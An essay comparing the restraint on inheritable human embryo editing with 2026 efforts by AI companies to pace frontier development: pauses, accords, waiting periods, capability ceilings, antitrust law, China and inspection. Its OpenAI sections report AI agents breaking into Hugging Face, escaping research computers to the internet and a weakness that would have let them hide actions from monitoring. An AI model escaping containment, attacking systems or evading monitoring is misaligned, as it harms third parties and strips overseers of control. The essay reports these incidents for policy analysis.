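Embryo selection can never work for a few couples, such as two people who both have the same recessive disease. It is difficult for many others because they produce few embryos, and a healthy embryo often fails to become a baby. NPR interviewed one such couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra. Nicole has a dominant mutation that causes bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, the couple had one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They have since given Origin three embryos with the mutation and invested in the company.

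Editing could help a couple like this by making more embryos usable. As an invented example, suppose they have four embryos, each with a 50% chance of being free of the mutation, and that each usable embryo has a 40% chance of becoming a baby. With selection alone, the couple's chance of a baby is about 59%. If editing made all four embryos usable, that chance would rise to 87%. But if editing also left half the embryos unfit to transfer, the chance would fall back to 59%, and the couple would have taken on new risks without improving their chance of a baby.

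Those risks would extend to embryos that don't need treatment. The best time to edit is at the one-cell stage, when a clinic usually can't tell which embryos have inherited the mutation, so it would have to edit all of them, including the half that haven't. Egli himself says editing is "not the method of choice" when other ways of preventing a disease do not carry its risks.

Critics also expect pressure to move beyond preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this for Origin, and outsiders can't be certain of anyone's motives, but the market gives a better reason for concern. If only a few couples can't use embryo selection, a company that has raised tens of millions of dollars will eventually need other customers, and healthy parents who want a taller or cleverer child are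 a far larger group. Other companies already test embryos for height and predicted IQ.

The boundary between prevention and enhancement is also unclear. Disabling PCSK9 in an embryo might lower a healthy person's risk of heart disease decades later, which is partly prevention and partly enhancement. Jerabek and colleagues chose the gene because scientists knew it well. They note that their edit would not qualify for use in a pregnancy under the National Academies' current recommendations, which allow only common, naturally occurring variants.

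### The law and the proposed moratorium

American law treats editing human embryos in the laboratory very differently from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. No federal law forbids a privately funded scientist from editing a human embryo, although some states restrict embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so charities, companies and universities have to fund it themselves.

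Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would need the FDA's permission, but since December 2015 a clause in the agency's annual budget has barred it from considering any application to use embryos with an inheritable genetic change. The FDA must treat such an application as if it had never arrived, so nobody can lawfully begin a trial. Congress has to renew the clause each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within weeks. If the clause lapsed, the FDA could consider a trial but could still refuse it.

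The clause does not apply in other countries. Hunt counts 70 whose laws prohibit germline editing, but many others do not. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", and there is a precedent. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. Zhang had replaced the mother's faulty mitochondria, which have a little DNA of their own, with a donor's. The FDA had not approved the technique, so he transferred the embryo in Mexico.

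Scientists have repeatedly called for international limits on inheritable editing, beyond those in national law. In March 2019, after He's announcement, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries proposed a worldwide moratorium on using it to start pregnancies, perhaps for five years. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. A third summit concluded in 2023 that inheritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium.

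Many members of those three groups develop gene therapies for patients who are already born, so they have commercial as well as ethical reasons to want restraint. Another scandal over edited babies could frighten patients and regulators away from those therapies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that a company moving too fast could also set back embryo editing itself. These risks give careful researchers a reason to police careless ones. They lacked that reason in 2018, when those who heard of He's plans mostly kept quiet.

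A ten-year limit forces a review, but it doesn't guarantee that the review will have better evidence. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, pointed out to Hunt that there is no way to test a pregnancy without a pregnancy and a child. Studies of animals and laboratory embryos can greatly reduce the uncertainty, but whoever goes first will still be experimenting on a person who could not consent.

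### How restraint could fail

Restraint on edited pregnancies would be failing if a clinic began offering them in a country chosen for its weak rules, or if someone produced an edited child without permission and kept their licence and investors. It would also be a bad sign if a legislature lifted its ban while most edited embryos were still mosaics. More embryo research, or more money for it, would not show that restraint had failed. Neither would a trial that a regulator approved openly after the safety problems were solved and the public had been consulted, because those were the conditions set in 2015.

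Restraint on embryo editing could fail in secret. McCarthy describes a gene-editing trial in Shanghai, not involving embryos, in which a young girl died in 2025. The hospital's ethics board linked her death to the treatment, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public. Journalists revealed it the following year. An edited pregnancy would be even easier to hide, since the child might look healthy and the parents would want privacy. The world learned about He's twins quickly because he wanted credit for them. A doctor who came second would get little credit and might face prison, so a clinic selling the procedure would have good reason to keep it secret.

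## Can AI developers slow down together?

An AI company can hide far more than a fertility clinic can, because it does nearly all its research in private and chooses when to sell the results. Still, in 2026 several AI companies said they were slowing down, or asked governments to slow the whole industry. How much these efforts achieved depends on what each company gave up, whether outsiders could check this, and what its rivals did meanwhile.

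### Early promises

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. No major developer paused, and no government intervened. Elon Musk signed the letter and started xAI the same year.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models, regardless of what other developers did. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei puts the leading American developers within a few months of one another, so this exception could apply most of the time.

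In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

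The signatories described something close to an assurance game. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would make it widely known that the industry might need to coordinate. This helps because a company that knows its rivals also want a way to slow down has less reason to assume they would cheat. But signing required little of them, and someone who wants the option of slowing down may never agree that it is time to use it.

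### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the next few months, both times after its AI agents had acted outside their limits. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, often using other software. In July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company halted one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Less than a week later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

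In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research computers, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

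Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI could still use the model internally, but dropping the release was probably a bigger sacrifice than 11 days of training, because the company had already paid to develop the model and could have sold it.

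Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

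OpenAI's rivals carried on while its training was paused, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic probably didn't know about the pause, which OpenAI made public a few days later, and that lack of knowledge is part of the problem. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

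These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop after a frightening incident, even in a close race. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before one, and a company that pauses to fix a problem has not agreed to slow its development overall.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave the Hugging Face attack as one reason for writing it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

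He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He used "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work could keep up, not halting it.

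Altman said he agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Endorsing the general idea did not commit anyone to a slower pace, but admitting evaluators is a risk for a company because they may find things it would prefer to keep quiet.

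METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, reports that METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. The post also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have an outside judgement they could not have had before, but they must take much of its basis on trust.

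On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described the agreement as relying on the companies' goodwill, and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on the speed of AI development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

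### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. The company had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

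Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow, including some who had led work on capabilities. Moving them may slow Anthropic more than the change of date does.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks it will hardly affect the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six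 weeks, so the run will start later but with better methods. The company may still lose customers to a rival whose model comes out first.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But Anthropic had told investors before the announcement, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing, that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Outsiders still can't check from the prospectus how long the delay is, or whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

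Meanwhile, developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, which reposts news and commentary. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently weren't alarmed by it.

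### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on all the leading companies, starting at 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend it.

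The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. A company trains a model and uses it for research, which produces a better model sooner. That model then speeds up the next round. With a 60-day wait, each round must take at least 60 days, so at most about six can happen in a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait also gives people time to study each model before it helps to build another. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

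The cost to research is smaller than the length of the wait, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work *g* times as fast as the old one does. If they have to wait *w* days to use it, they lose

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days of progress. If the new model would make them 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days and a 14-day wait just over two. If it would double their speed, the same waits cost 30 days and seven. A waiting period therefore slows ordinary progress only slightly but has much more effect when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when a runaway is most likely.

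Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland have estimated the total effect over many rounds:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

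The last column comes from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate models, because both relied on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a wide range of outcomes, and that he generously assumed the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

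The second assumption matters because Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten improvements, none significant alone, and use each one for research immediately. Preventing this would require comparing each model with one from some months earlier.

Even without such evasion, 126 days is about a third of a year, and Amodei said in September that the industry could use an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals as they stand would not provide that much time. Amodei also wants an agency to set capability thresholds and to block companies from training or using models that cross them unless safety has improved to match, but he has not suggested values for the thresholds.

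Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. A cap also slows research continuously, whereas a threshold has no effect until someone reaches it. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

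### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI whose goals matched its developers' intentions might escape human control if it became too clever for people to understand. They therefore want companies to agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold.

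In *Today's AI safety posts*, the blogger Manton Reece writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it gets (Reece, 2026). A speed limit alone would still let AI reach any level of intelligence eventually, and companies could race each other to a ceiling on intelligence if there were no speed limit.

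OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

A shared number would help, and Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who first proposed using perplexity, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could comply with a threshold while making its model much more capable in other ways. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them.

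The proposal also lacks most of the terms an agreement would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. He and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Outsiders can't test that commitment until there is a limit that OpenAI could break.

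### Rules that protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, wrote that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee the officials who could block a model. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can afford testing, evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait, but that a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

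Amodei replies that the law would apply only to frontier companies. This protects most start-ups, but not one about to catch up. The objection is also stronger against some of his proposals than others. Audits have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on a small company. A waiting period mostly hurts whoever is ahead, because a follower whose model does not advance the frontier could start using it immediately. A freeze on capability would protect the leaders most if it held followers at their current level, but a ceiling set at the same level for everyone would let followers catch up.

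A 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is better evidence of self-interest. Politico reported on the bill in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would change the wording on state laws.

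Amodei took a tougher position in his November essay. He wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of the essay, strongly supports both points. The essay isn't binding, though, and the wording Anthropic backs in the next bill will better show what it wants.

### Antitrust law

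Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. An agreement to train models more slowly or release them later could look very similar. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

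Good intentions might not protect such a pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that the law assumes competition is beneficial, and refused to make an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services.

AI developers could slow down without breaking antitrust law in several ways. A law that makes every company wait is not a private agreement between them, and companies may generally lobby for such a law together. Congress could also grant an exemption. A company can slow down alone and hope that others copy it, as Anthropic has done, provided it makes no agreement with them. Competitors can also usually share safety research and develop technical standards.

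Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to OpenAI's proposal, which relies on agreement between laboratories and gives governments no specific role. It is a weak argument against Anthropic's, because Amodei wants Congress to set the rules.

### Would China follow?

Trump has offered little political support for legislation. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. He was more open to talking with China. After President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next round was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

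Neither the American nor the Chinese government announced a limit on AI development, but a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American agents attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to tell China that nobody had ordered the attack.

How much the United States could slow down without an agreement depends on how far behind China is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months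 to the estimate.

Part of China's progress also depends on America's. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation. They can also copy methods that others have already shown to work, and buy training data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It cites an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

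If American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not close at all. But this delay would not be pacing, because American companies would keep developing more powerful models internally.

Limiting the computing power used for research would slow development itself and shorten the United States' lead, though the loss may be smaller than it sounds. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if that advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. By this rough calculation, halving American laboratories' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without falling behind.

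These estimates are uncertain because there is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps, and because the companies are trying to stop it. Anthropic says its new defences seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection in programming, where customers can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes. China appears to have copied more in programming than in any other area, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

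Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and would rely on chip export controls to protect the American lead while American companies slow down.

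Their disagreement is mainly about how long safety work will take. If another year would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down mostly alone. If it takes ten years, no plausible US lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China would work. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so there is good reason to start negotiating now.

### What inspectors would need to see

Any agreement on pace would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors would have to follow the chips that AI runs on, the large training runs that produce new models, and what companies do with those models afterwards:

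| What to observe | How outsiders could observe it | How a company could evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and visits to data centres | Smuggle chips or rent computing abroad |
| Large training runs | Electricity use and records of computing jobs | Split a run between sites or disguise it as ordinary work |
| Internal use of models | Records of which model worked on which project | Label capability research as safety work |

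Chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Training runs are harder to monitor. A data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing, so an inspector would need access to the computers or their records.

Verification is weakest for internal use, which is what a waiting period controls. A model that Anthropic has finished training can start work on its successor without any new building, chip or public release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or recording which projects used the new model. The exemption for safety work makes checking even harder. A technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the AI a better research assistant. Amodei suggests that such cases could be judged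 by an evaluator, who would need to understand the work and see it as it happens.

Embedded evaluators could monitor a company's internal use of AI better than anyone outside, provided that the company lets them see the relevant records and publish what they find. But the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's evaluators such access, for fear of spying. Each country would probably have to rely on counting the other's chips and monitoring its data centres, and would learn much less about internal use.

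This matters more the longer an agreement lasts. A company that secretly broke a 14-day rule would usually gain only a few days of progress, so its rivals could tolerate quite poor inspection, but a company or country that secretly broke a halt of several years might win the race. The long international slowdown that Lifland wants would therefore need much better inspection than Anthropic's two-week wait, inside Chinese companies as well as American ones.
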